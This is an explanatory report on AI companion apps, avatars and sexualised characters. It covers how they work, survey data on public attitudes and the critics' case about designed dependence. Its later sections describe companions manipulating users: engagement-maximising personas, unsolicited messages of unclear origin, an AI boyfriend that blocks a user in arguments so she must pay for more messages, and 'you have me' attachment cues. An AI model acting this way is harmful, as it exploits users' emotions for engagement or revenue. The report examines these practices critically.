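# Public attitudes to AI companions, animated avatars and sexualised AI characters, and the debate over their harms

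## What AI companions, animated avatars and sexualised characters are

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Users talk to it as a friend, confidant, mentor or partner, by text, by voice and increasingly through an animated face. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active companion apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025.

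Public debate about AI companions tends to conflate apps built for relationships, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT that people turn to for company, and characters with an animated or sexualised body. These are different in practice, and an objection to one may not apply to another. For example, an objection to an animated girlfriend who undresses on request doesn't apply to a widower who chats to ChatGPT in the evenings. Someone worried about his isolation would still be worried if no chatbot had a body.

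### Apps, uses and bodies

Dedicated companion apps sell a relationship with an AI character. Replika, made by Luka, gives each user a single character to customise and shows it as an animated figure in a room the user can furnish. Nomi also centres on one character, though subscribers can create more. HiWaifu, Linky and Character.AI are closer to catalogues of characters, and on Character.AI users write characters for other users to talk to. Paradot has features of both kinds of app.

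Gill's *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, a paper for the American Institute for Boys and Men, says companion apps differ from ChatGPT or Claude in three ways: they adapt to the user's mood and preferences, they start and sustain conversations, and they present a quasi-person who expresses care and loyalty. These are mostly differences of emphasis, and the remaining distinction is purpose. General assistants now also store memories and speak aloud, and *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying software.

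A chatbot's purpose depends partly on its user. In this report, "companion use" means using any chatbot, including a general-purpose one, for company, emotional support or romance. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes users who blur the distinction marketing makes between companions and assistants. *AI Companions* (Linthicum and six co-authors, 2026), a report that followed a workshop run by Stanford and the AI company Anthropic, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".

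Even on a dedicated platform, people's stated reasons for using chatbots are a poor guide to how they use them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that only 11.8% of its Character.AI users picked companionship as their main reason, yet 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one companion-like conversation. The last two figures don't measure how many people are in love with a chatbot, because a single conversation was enough to count towards the 92.9% and some of these exchanges were role-play in which the romance was part of a story.

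The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice-activated speakers. New York's definition is narrower because it also requires the system to store information between sessions and ask emotional questions unprompted, according to Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also finds California's definition slightly broader. Read literally, California's definition may well cover ChatGPT, since few people use it only for work.

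Survey questions have the same difficulty. Robb presents research by Common Sense Media, a US children's media organisation, and gives the definition its survey showed to teenagers. The definition excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions, but included chatting about one's day and talking through feelings. A teenager who talked to ChatGPT about a bad afternoon could reasonably have reported using an AI companion.

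An animated avatar is a moving face or body through which a chatbot appears to speak and react. A sexualised character is an AI character whose makers designed its looks, voice or behaviour to arouse users or invite sexual talk. Either can exist without the other. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted sessions with five popular apps and noted every instance of erotic or objectifying content and of anthropomorphic design, meaning human traits such as feelings or a personal history.

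| App | Characters on offer | Human-like traits noted | Erotic or objectifying content noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | One, built by the user | 51 | 0 |
| Nomi | One, more with a subscription | 25 | 2 |
| Paradot | The user's own and other users' | 58 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | Catalogue, mainly anime | 19 | 2 |
| Linky | Catalogue, with gambling-style games | 18 | 24 |

The counts are rough because they rest on annotators' judgement and on test accounts, for which the researchers registered as male and asked for female characters. Still, the two most human-like apps contained little or no sexual material. Linky had by far the most sexual material and the fewest human-like traits, and its catalogue consists largely of profiles of highly sexualised women. The best-known character to combine companionship, animation and sexual content is Ani, an anime girlfriend with a sexually explicit script.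 Elon Musk's company xAI placed the character inside its general-purpose chatbot, Grok.

### How a companion is made

AI companions run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Companion makers do not always build their own model. Replika combines its own models with other companies' and adds scripted dialogue. Replika was once 90% scripts and retrieval, in which software picks a ready-made reply, according to *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the app's founder.

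A language model has no particular character by default, so the maker adds a persona, a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the conversation and that the user normally never sees. Some became public when Grok's website exposed them. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes the one for a conspiracy theorist, which describes the character's voice, favourite websites and suspicions, and tells the model to "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." On Character.AI, users wrote the personas. *Character Book*, the company's guide for them, says they can create an interesting character in under a minute. It explains that replies depend not only on the written attributes but also on ratings from past conversations, users' descriptions of themselves, and the current chat. It also notes that a character designed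 for a word game may follow the user onto a different subject.

Companion apps also add memory. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app stores facts about the user and feeds the relevant ones back to the model with each new message. Replika users can read, add and delete some memories in a tab, while a deeper system draws on patterns across their whole conversation history. Memory lets a companion ask "How did the interview go?" and creates much of the sense of a shared past. It also often fails. Some apps advertised "infinite" memory, which Rauh and colleagues class as misleading, and one otherwise satisfied subscriber complains on Replika's store page that the companion forgets things they have only just discussed.

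Voice and timing affect users more than their technical simplicity would suggest, though they don't make answers more accurate. Rijo lists the cues that court documents from December 2024 attributed to Character.AI: a typing indicator, an "um" or "uh", a pause as if someone were composing a reply, and a voice with tone and inflection.

An avatar gives an AI companion a face and a setting. Replika's avatar stands in its room and has a "diary" of what it supposedly did while the user was away. Paradot's characters have jobs and home cities, as in a dating profile. Some avatars are still pictures, while others are animated. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes xAI's characters as animated in 3D and reacting with movements and expressions.

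Unlike most software, companion apps often message the user first. Replika advertises "proactive check-ins", and Linky sends many unsolicited messages, some from AI characters and some apparently from other people, without making clear which are which.

These services cost money to run, and most users pay nothing. According to Rijo, under 5% of users across the category subscribe, and Character.AI's paid tier costs $9.99 a month. Companies also make money from advertising and in-app currencies. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, explains that Replika's users buy "gems" with real money and spend them on clothes, furniture and personality traits. In Replika, Linky and Paradot, users also move up through levels that unlock features such as greater intimacy with the character.

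AI companion businesses need people to come back, and designers have measured this from early on. Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in 2014 with the persona of a 19-year-old woman. Its engineers Zhou, Li and Gao (2018) report in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that they optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session and reached an average of 23. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) gives the longest single session in China as 29 hours and 33 minutes, and presents such figures as proof of the chatbot's value in users' daily lives. A critic would see the same session as a sign of a problem, and its length alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

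### Why people respond to software as if it were someone

The response is much older than today's AI companions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned each sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase, all without understanding what the person had typed. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep the last part, swap the pronouns and reply "What makes you think I hate you". It could also store a remark containing the word "my" and bring it up later when it found no keyword, a crude forerunner of today's memory features.

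Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects a patient's words back as questions. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The program could work with almost no knowledge because its users supplied the understanding themselves. Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human.

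Other users knew they were talking to a program and responded anyway. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that users still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked. The famous case is his secretary, who had watched him build it for months and, after a few exchanges with it, asked him to leave the room. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, quote his account from his 1976 book. The story is one man's recollection, and it may be weaker evidence than its fame suggests, since a person can want privacy to write in a diary without thinking of the diary as a friend.

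Controlled experiments followed in the 1990s. Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber of Stanford University published "Computers Are Social Actors" in 1994. In one of their experiments, students took a lesson from a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. Students who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different one, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. Other experiments found that people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices. Nass argued that cues such as language and turn-taking automatically trigger people's social habits, even if they don't believe that a computer has feelings.

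It is unclear whether the habit will last. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and reported in 2023 that people no longer showed the effect with desktop computers, so familiarity may weaken it. But a desktop computer displaying text is a weaker stimulus than a character that speaks warmly and asks about the user's family.

A popular remedy is to tell users that a companion is not human. California's law requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake a companion for a human and, by default, reminders at least every three hours for users known to be minors. A notice can correct a false belief, but Weizenbaum's secretary already knew she was talking to a program.

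### From Replika to December 2026

Rijo gives the dates for the launches of Replika and Character.AI, the Google deal and New York's law.

- 2017: Luka releases Replika, which grew out of a chatbot that New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* traces to Kuyda's grief for a friend.
- 2022: Character.AI, the work of two former Google researchers, opens to the public.
- February 2023: Replika withdraws erotic role-play, and many users protest.
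- August 2024: Google pays roughly $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brings back Character.AI's founders.
- 14 July 2025: xAI launches Ani, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*.
- 13 October 2025: California's governor approves Senate Bill 243.
- 14 October 2025: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announces plans to allow erotica for verified adults.
- 5 November 2025: New York's law on companions takes effect.
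- November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, as Robb notes.
- July 2026: New Chinese rules against AI partners set off a wave of virtual break-ups, which Davies (2026), in *‘This is like being told the date of my lover’s death’*, describes.
- October 2026: Character.AI announces its bankruptcy.
- November 2026: Apple sets an 18+ rating for romantic or sexual companion apps, with effect by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026).

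### Four questions

Disputes about these products often go wrong because evidence on one question does duty for another.

Surveys can measure whether people approve of AI companions, animated avatars and sexualised characters, within the limits of their wording and samples, but approval is weak evidence of whether these products cause harm. Smoking was respectable for decades while it killed people, and many harmless things have disgusted most people.

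Public approval doesn't show whether an AI companion harms the people who use it, and neither do most simple correlations. If lonely people seek out companions, users will be lonelier than average even if the product helps them. To test for harm, researchers need to follow people over time or, better, assign some to use a companion and others not to.

The usual concern about harm to others is spillover, a change in how users see or treat people that results from how they treat an AI character. A user who is cruel to a chatbot has not mistreated a person, so the evidence has to concern behaviour towards people, such as partners, colleagues or women in general.

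Some people think AI companions and sexualised characters could be wrong even if nobody is worse off. On this view, an "I missed you" from a program is deceptive because nothing missed the user, even if the user enjoys hearing it. Others object to a character in the form of a woman who can never refuse, and would object even if every user went on to treat women impeccably. Defenders answer that adults have always had private fantasies and fictions, and that a fantasy with no victim is nobody else's business. No experiment will settle this disagreement, although experiments can establish whether these fantasies have victims.

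Linthicum reports that participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed over how far companies should restrict erotic role-play between adults and their chatbots, and over where protection becomes paternalism. Better data would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because part of it is about what adults should be free to choose. People can also consistently think a product is wrong and still want the law to let adults use it, just as many think adultery is wrong but don't want it outlawed.

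## What surveys find about public acceptance and worry

More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for support with loneliness than think they help. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, from the non-partisan Pew Research Center, reports a survey of 3,488 US adults conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. Pew asked whether AI chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. On loneliness, 39% said "hurt", 19% said "help", 14% said neither, and 27% were not sure.

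Pew recruits its survey panel at random, so this survey uses a probability sample. Many other surveys on AI companions use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer and usually earn small rewards for taking part.

| US adults, on loneliness | More hurt | More help | Not sure | "Hurt" among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 19% | 27% | 67% |
| Ages 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
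| Ages 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| Ages 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| Ages 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |
| White | 43% | 16% | 28% | 73% |
| Hispanic | 35% | 23% | 26% | 60% |
| Black | 30% | 21% | 34% | 59% |
| Asian | 25% | 37% | 22% | 40% |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to say chatbots do more to hurt (49%), but no other age group is more likely to say that chatbots help. Under-30s stand out because few of them are unsure. Among people who took a side, they were about as negative as adults in general, and the over-65s were the most negative. It is striking that under-30s think no better of using chatbots for emotional support than everyone else does, since they are the age group most likely to do it.

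Asian adults were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people said "help" than "hurt" on loneliness. Pew interviewed them only in English, and the exact size of the gap is uncertain because they are a small part of the sample. Even in a larger Pew survey that February, the margin of error for Asian adults was 5.6 percentage points. Asian adults were similarly optimistic across Pew's questions on AI, even after accounting for education and income. White adults were the most negative group. Gender, education and income made little or no difference.

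Opinion also depends on the problem. The public is much more evenly divided on stress, where 29% say chatbots do more to hurt and 22% say they do more to help, than on depression, where the figures are 36% and 17%. Adults under 50 split almost equally on stress. About three in ten adults are unsure on each question, rising to 46% of over-65s on depression. With so many people undecided, a few well-publicised cases could probably still move opinion a long way in either direction.

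People are less pessimistic about how chatbots affect them personally. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew's February survey of 5,119 US adults, about half of whom used chatbots. Of those users, 72% said chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships with other people, 15% said they hurt and 13% said they help. On their own happiness, 16% said chatbots help and 9% said they hurt. These answers are consistent with the June results, because most chatbot users never use one for company and so have no reason to expect much effect on their friendships.

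### How acceptance falls as intimacy rises

Many people who accept an AI companion for someone lonely don't accept an AI romantic partner. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs public consultations on AI, found that 54% consider AI companions acceptable for lonely people, 17% consider AI romantic partners acceptable and 11% would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI. These figures are from its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which summarises seven rounds of online consultation with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

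Intimacy explains only part of this decline. The 54% figure is for companionship for lonely people, which invites sympathy, while the 17% figure is for romance, with no mention of who needs it. The 11% figure is also for romance, but respondents were judging themselves rather than other people. A fairer survey would ask about friendship and romance for the same lonely person. The index also does not give the wording of each question or the number of people who answered it, so it is hard to know how respondents understood "acceptable".

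The 54% seems to clash with Pew's finding that twice as many Americans see harm as see help for the lonely. Some of the gap probably comes from the samples, since one is global and the other American, but the questions also differ. Someone can think chatbots are a poor remedy for loneliness and still find it acceptable for a lonely person to use one. In the global consultations, about one in five said they would rely on an AI's emotional support even knowing that it wasn't "genuine". Respondents were much stricter about children, and 73.1% supported actively discouraging children's attachment to AI.

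A survey on romance alone gave a similar result. *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports the answers of 1,000 US adults on 11 May 2026 to a survey run and sponsored by the polling company Verasight. They were asked how likely they would be, "if given the opportunity", to "consider AI as a potential romantic partner". Most (88%) answered "not likely at all", and 5% answered "somewhat unlikely". Another 8% said they were likely to, and a quarter of that group answered "very likely".

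The answer scale offered three degrees of likely and only two of unlikely. This imbalance tends to push answers towards the side with more options, which makes the overwhelming refusal more convincing. The 8% figure deserves less confidence. Verasight recruits partly through random samples of addresses and phone numbers and partly through online targeting, and gives a margin of error of 3.3 points. Some of the people who said yes to such an unusual question were probably joking or answering carelessly.

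### Six markets from Indonesia to Britain

Attitudes to intimate AI differ far more between countries than between most groups of Americans. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong for Star X Gen, a Tokyo media company. The news agency AFP had exclusive access to the results, and outlets including GMA News (*Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance*) and the Jamaica Observer (1 June 2026) ran its story.

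YouGov asked whether "AI intimacy companions" would improve human happiness over the next decade, first through emotional support and then through deeper connection and sexual wellbeing. These are the shares who expected an improvement in connection and sexual wellbeing:

| Market | Share |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | 50% |
| Hong Kong | 34% |
| Japan | 24% |
| United States | 20% |
| Germany | 15% |
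| Britain | 9% |

All three Asian markets came out ahead of all three Western ones, which YouGov described as a profound split. The distances between markets don't fit that description very well, since Japan is 4 points from the United States and 26 from Indonesia. The results could as easily mean that Indonesia is unusual. Online panels in Indonesia may also draw heavily on younger people in cities, who would be more favourable in most countries.

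A bigger problem is that "AI intimacy companions" covered everything from chatbots to sex dolls. If a respondent in Leeds pictured a doll and one in Jakarta pictured a chat app, the difference in their answers would look cultural. YouGov also asked for a forecast about human happiness, which doesn't measure approval, because someone could find the products distasteful and still expect them to make many people happier.

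Expectations also differed by age. About half of people aged 18 to 24 (48%) and 25 to 34 (47%) expected an improvement in emotional support, compared with about a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Fewer in the two younger groups expected an improvement in connection and sexual wellbeing (32% and 38%), and the drop was larger among the 18 to 24s. When YouGov asked about using an "AI intimacy doll", 17% of all respondents said they would consider it and 59% said they would not.

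Many respondents had probably never come across AI companions. Quinn, in *Could AI Replace Human Friendship?*, reports a separate YouGov survey in which only about 14% of UK adults were familiar with the idea. Britain's 9% may therefore reflect first reactions to the phrase "AI intimacy companion". Companies still have to deal with that reaction, but it could change as people encounter the products or meet someone who uses them.

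### Whether an AI romance is cheating

The evidence on infidelity is much weaker. It comes from Vantage Point Dallas Counseling's *Artificial Romance*, an undated survey of 1,012 US adults from SurveyMonkey's opt-in audience. The firm asked about a person in a committed relationship who also has a romantic or intimate relationship with an AI.

| Age | Cheating and unacceptable | Cheating but acceptable | Not cheating |
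|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| 30–44 | 52% | 17% | 30% |
| 45–60 | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| 60 and over | 42% | 7% | 50% |

Young adults were the most likely to call it both cheating and unacceptable, and the firm emphasises that they were the strictest. But the share who call it cheating at all, which is the sum of the first two columns, is highest among people aged 45 to 60, at 71%. The younger groups are close behind, at 67% and 70%, and only the over-60s are evenly divided.

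One explanation for the older group's answers is that they don't think a spouse can have an affair with a program. They might think a man who flirts with ChatGPT is foolish but not unfaithful. That would fit YouGov's finding that older people expect the least from AI intimacy. The survey can't confirm this explanation, and other answers from the same sample are so odd that even the basic pattern needs checking in a probability sample.

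### Why usage figures conflict

Published figures for companion use range from 4% of US adults to about half of Global Dialogues participants. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 54.5% of parents and 42.2% of non-parents used AI companions. Most of the variation arises because the surveys counted different things and asked different groups of people.

Pew's February survey has the narrowest wording. Pew asked chatbot users, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" and listed "For companionship" as one item. Eight per cent of users said yes, or 4% of all adults. For "emotional support or advice", 20% of users said yes, or 10% of all adults. Men and women were equally likely to use chatbots for companionship, while women were slightly more likely to seek emotional support. People have to think of what they do as "companionship" to say yes, and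 some who chat to ChatGPT every evening might not.

Elon University in North Carolina, which has no connection with Elon Musk, used a far broader definition. Its national survey, *The Rise of AI Companions*, has the same title as the 2025 study of Character.AI users but is a separate work. YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users between 18 and 22 May 2026 and selected from them a sample that matched the adult population on age, gender, race and education. The university counted as a companion user anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing situations, and romantic chat. By that definition, 27% of online adults are companion users.

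Entertainment accounts for much of Elon's count of companion users. Two-thirds of them had used AI to entertain themselves, and asking Gemini for a limerick would be enough to qualify. Pew found that 25% of US adults use chatbots for fun or entertainment, nearly the share Elon counted for all seven purposes together. Lee Rainie, who directs the Elon centre, acknowledges that some respondents may be "fooling around with language models for the novelty of it". One companion user, asked by Elon to describe their relationship with AI, wrote that "the idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me".

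The detailed tables in *The Rise of AI Companions* list the seven uses separately. Multiplying each share of companion users by 27% gives the share of all online adults.

| Use in the past six months | Share of Elon's companion users | Share of online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 17.8% |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10.3% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 8.6% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 7.8% |
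| Loneliness | 20% | 5.4% |
| Role-playing scenarios | 17% | 4.6% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2.4% |

For romance, the calculation is 0.09 × 0.27 = 0.0243, or about one online adult in 41. Sampling error of roughly two points either way on the 9% gives a range of 1.9% to 3.0%. Some of those people will have flirted with a chatbot once out of curiosity, or written a love story with one, so the share in anything like a romantic relationship with an AI is probably lower. Embarrassment would lower this estimate, because some people won't admit to a romance with software even in an online questionnaire with no interviewer.

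Elon's question about loneliness is the better comparison with Pew. Elon found that 5.4% of online adults had turned to AI when lonely, which is close to Pew's 4% of all adults who use chatbots for companionship. The two surveys used different panels and wording, and their headline figures are almost seven times apart, but their results on similar questions are close. This is a good reason to trust both, and to be wary of anyone who quotes the 27% as the share of Americans with an AI companion.

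Wording affected the results even within Elon's own survey. When companion users chose among three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant. When asked directly later in the survey whether they considered AI to be a friend, 31% of the same people said yes. The first question had included a middle option, "mostly a tool" with some friendly conversations, which 38% chose. Some of those people apparently said yes when the second question didn't offer that option.

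Few companion users in surveys use a dedicated companion app. Among Elon's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, and only 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most. The typical companion user sometimes talks to a general assistant about their life. Most (59%) would rather talk to friends and family, while 11% preferred AI and 27% valued both similarly. A majority expected AI to increase social isolation and loneliness, and 35% said their chatbot agrees with them too much.

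### Young people

The polling organisation Gallup found much more companion use among young people. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026, according to the Russian news report *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026). Of those surveyed, 33% used AI for companionship, while 82% used it to look up information and 68% to ask for advice.

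Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes the 33% figure inconsistently, writing at one point that 33% "had an AI companion" and at another that 33% "used it as a companion". The first phrase suggests an ongoing relationship with a named character, while the second could describe a single evening's use. Since the figure appears alongside looking things up and asking for advice, it most likely describes a way of using AI.

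The 33% is also an average across very different countries. Young people in the United States, Britain and Canada used AI least, and nearly half of them had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Daily use was about twice as common in Brazil as in those three countries. In most countries, people with an AI companion most often rated the relationship as medium quality. Almost half of those in Australia rated it as high quality, but only 12% of those in Poland did. Those who used AI for companionship also reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers could not tell which came first.

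Other youth surveys report similar figures but measure different things. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports that roughly a third of US and Brazilian teenagers frequently use chatbots for role-play, for expressing their feelings or for company. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes research in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth ministry. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed said they had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in it than in some friends or relatives.

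At the high end, Common Sense Media's 2025 survey found that 72% of US teenagers had ever used an AI companion. The survey defined companions broadly and counted even a single use. The gap between 72% and a third is about what one would expect between ever trying something and making a habit of it.

### The 28% romance figure

Vantage Point also reports from its survey that 28% of US adults have at least one intimate or romantic relationship with an AI, which it calls alarming. If that were true, more Americans would be in AI romances than Elon counted for all seven of its purposes combined, including jokes. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 49% of US adults use chatbots at all, so more than half of chatbot users would have to be romantically involved with one. The 28% figure is also more than three times the share who told Verasight they were likely even to consider such a relationship.

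Part of the explanation is that the firm counted casual sexual chat as an intimate relationship. One participant who had such chats told it, "I don't see it as a relationship." But a loose definition can't account for everything. The systems participants said they had a relationship of any kind with included a programming assistant, Amazon's Alexa and the writing checker Grammarly, which ranked one place above Replika. Among those who reported an AI romance, more said they were in a consensual relationship with several people than said they were married or in a similar long-term commitment, which is hard to believe of any cross-section of American adults.

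Answers like these are a known weakness of opt-in panels. Some members rush through questionnaires to collect the reward and tend to say yes to whatever they are asked. In a 2022 experiment, Pew asked members of an opt-in panel whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said they did.

Careless answers have little effect on the results when opinion is divided, but they can greatly inflate estimates of rare behaviour. If 2% of people really have an AI partner and 5% of respondents say yes to everything, the survey will report about 7%, and most of those yes answers will be false. Matching the sample to the census doesn't fix this, because it doesn't separate careless respondents from careful ones. Vantage Point matched its sample in this way and also removed some answers it judged to be in bad faith. Elon's 2.4% also comes from an online panel, so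 it too could be somewhat too high.

| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| *The Rise of AI Companions* | Online US adults | Any of seven uses, including amusement, in six months | 27% |
| *The Rise of AI Companions* | Online US adults | Romantic chat in six months | 2.4% |
| Gallup, as told by Gault | Ages 15–22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
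| Young Life, as told by Crossmap News | Young people in 11 countries | Saying they have an AI companion | Over a third |
| Vantage Point Dallas Counseling | US adults in an opt-in panel | An "intimate or romantic" relationship, including casual sexual chat | 28% |

Even with random recruitment, most people decline to take part. For Pew's February survey, 12% of those invited answered the recruitment questionnaire, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those were still active by February, and 87% of the members Pew then contacted took part. Multiplied together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Pew adjusts the results so that the sample resembles the population, but it can't adjust for every difference. For example, people who dislike dealing with strangers may be both less likely to join a panel and more likely to want an AI companion.

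The Global Dialogues have a more obvious bias. People take part online through an interface that uses AI, which must put off many who avoid the technology. This would help explain why 67% of participants use AI for emotional support at least monthly, while only 10% of US adults told Pew they ever do. It also suggests that the public in those 70 countries may be less accepting than the 54%, 17% and 11% imply.

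Chat logs offer a check on these self-reports. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Because this figure measures messages rather than people, it is compatible with Pew's finding that one in five chatbot users say they seek emotional support or advice. If those users devoted a tenth of their messages to it and sent about as many messages as everyone else, such messages would make up 2% of the total. ChatGPT's logs also leave out Replika, Character.AI and other apps that people use specifically for company.

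### Who pays for the surveys

Several sponsors have something to gain from a striking result. Vantage Point treats couples for infidelity, and its report ends with advice for readers who feel drawn to AI intimacy. Young Life offers teenagers friendship in person, so evidence that they are confiding in AI supports its mission. Verasight's one-question release advertises its own polling. Gallup's launch page for the youth study, *Boston Children's Hospital*, names Pinterest in its title, which suggests the social media company was a partner. Any such interest would be more relevant to the study's findings about scrolling than to its findings about AI.

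A survey can be accurate even when its sponsor has an interest in the result. Young Life's figure is almost the same as Gallup's, and the two have no obvious shared agenda. Sponsors have the most influence over which questions are asked and which result goes in the headline. Star X Gen shaped the six-market results by putting chatbots and sex dolls in one category, and Vantage Point could have led with the 72% of its participants who reported no AI romance.

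### Animated and sexualised characters

None of these surveys included a question about companions with animated faces or characters designed to arouse their users. YouGov's doll question is about a physical object, and the term "AI intimacy companions" is too broad to show what respondents objected to. Answers about AI romance don't show attitudes to these features either, because a romance can take place entirely in text.

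Data on use are only slightly better. In the Elon survey, 13% of companion users, or about 3.5% of online adults, had customised their chatbot's physical characteristics. The share was 17% among users under 45 and 3% among older users. A written description or a still picture would presumably count, so these figures don't measure how many people use animated avatars. Nineteen per cent had used Grok, but that figure doesn't show how many had opened Ani, the anime girlfriend inside it. Ani ranked 19th in Vantage Point's list of AI systems that people claimed a relationship with.

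Many people who reject AI romance would probably reject Ani even more strongly, because they object to pornography or to the way the character portrays women. Others might see a cartoon girlfriend as a crude game and be more troubled by a plain-text companion that someone confides in every night. A pollster could test whether animation and sexual content change people's views by asking three randomly chosen groups the same question about the same companion. One group would read about it as text only, another as an animated figure, and the third as an animated figure that flirts and undresses.

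## The case that companion products are designed to create dependence

Critics accuse the makers of AI companions of building products that are hard to leave. People grow attached to things that respond warmly to them, even things they know are machines, and companies earn more when users stay. Critics conclude that companies will tend to choose designs that deepen attachment beyond what is good for the user.

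The sociologist Sherry Turkle made the point about attachment in the 1990s, when the machine was a toy called the Tamagotchi. It went on sale in 1996 and had an animated creature that died if its owner neglected it. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) plays archive recordings of Turkle, who said that engineers were making "objects that push on our evolutionary buttons". She argued that people respond to anything that seems to need their care, and that they credit even very simple machines with life and mind. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA won people over by seeming to listen and the Tamagotchi by seeming to need them, and an AI companion can do both.

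*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) contrasts human partners, who meet each other's needs out of mutual interest, with the company behind an AI partner, which profits when the user invests in the relationship. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design*, Claire Boine, who works on technology law at the European University Institute, discusses how apps that are free to start can foster dependency.

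The exact incentive depends on how a company makes money. An app that shows advertisements gains from every extra minute of use. A company that charges a flat monthly subscription gains more from keeping subscribers than from long chats, because a subscriber who chats all night costs it more in computing than one who drops in twice a week. An app with a free daily allowance gains when users run out of messages before they want to stop. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend, on an app called BIMOBIMO, would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

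A company's incentive to create dependence doesn't prove that it designs its products to do so. Dentists, for example, profit from tooth decay without causing it. Critics also need evidence of how the products behave.

### How companions hold on to users

Much of the most vivid evidence comes from Chen and Hiniker's interviews with 16 people who had a romantic relationship with an AI when they were about 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. The researchers recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people who had already posted about their AI partners. A sample like this can show what companions sometimes do, often word for word, but not how common it is.

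A companion is always available, which no friend can be. One Replika user was afraid of reaching college still single and dying alone with her cats. Her companion told her she would meet plenty of people and added, "you have me". She said this made it seem more like a person than a tool. When she later said she wanted to go out and talk to people, the companion encouraged her and reminded her that until then she always had it. It's hard to fault either reply by itself, but critics worry about the cumulative effect, because talking to a companion that is always available will often be easier than phoning someone.

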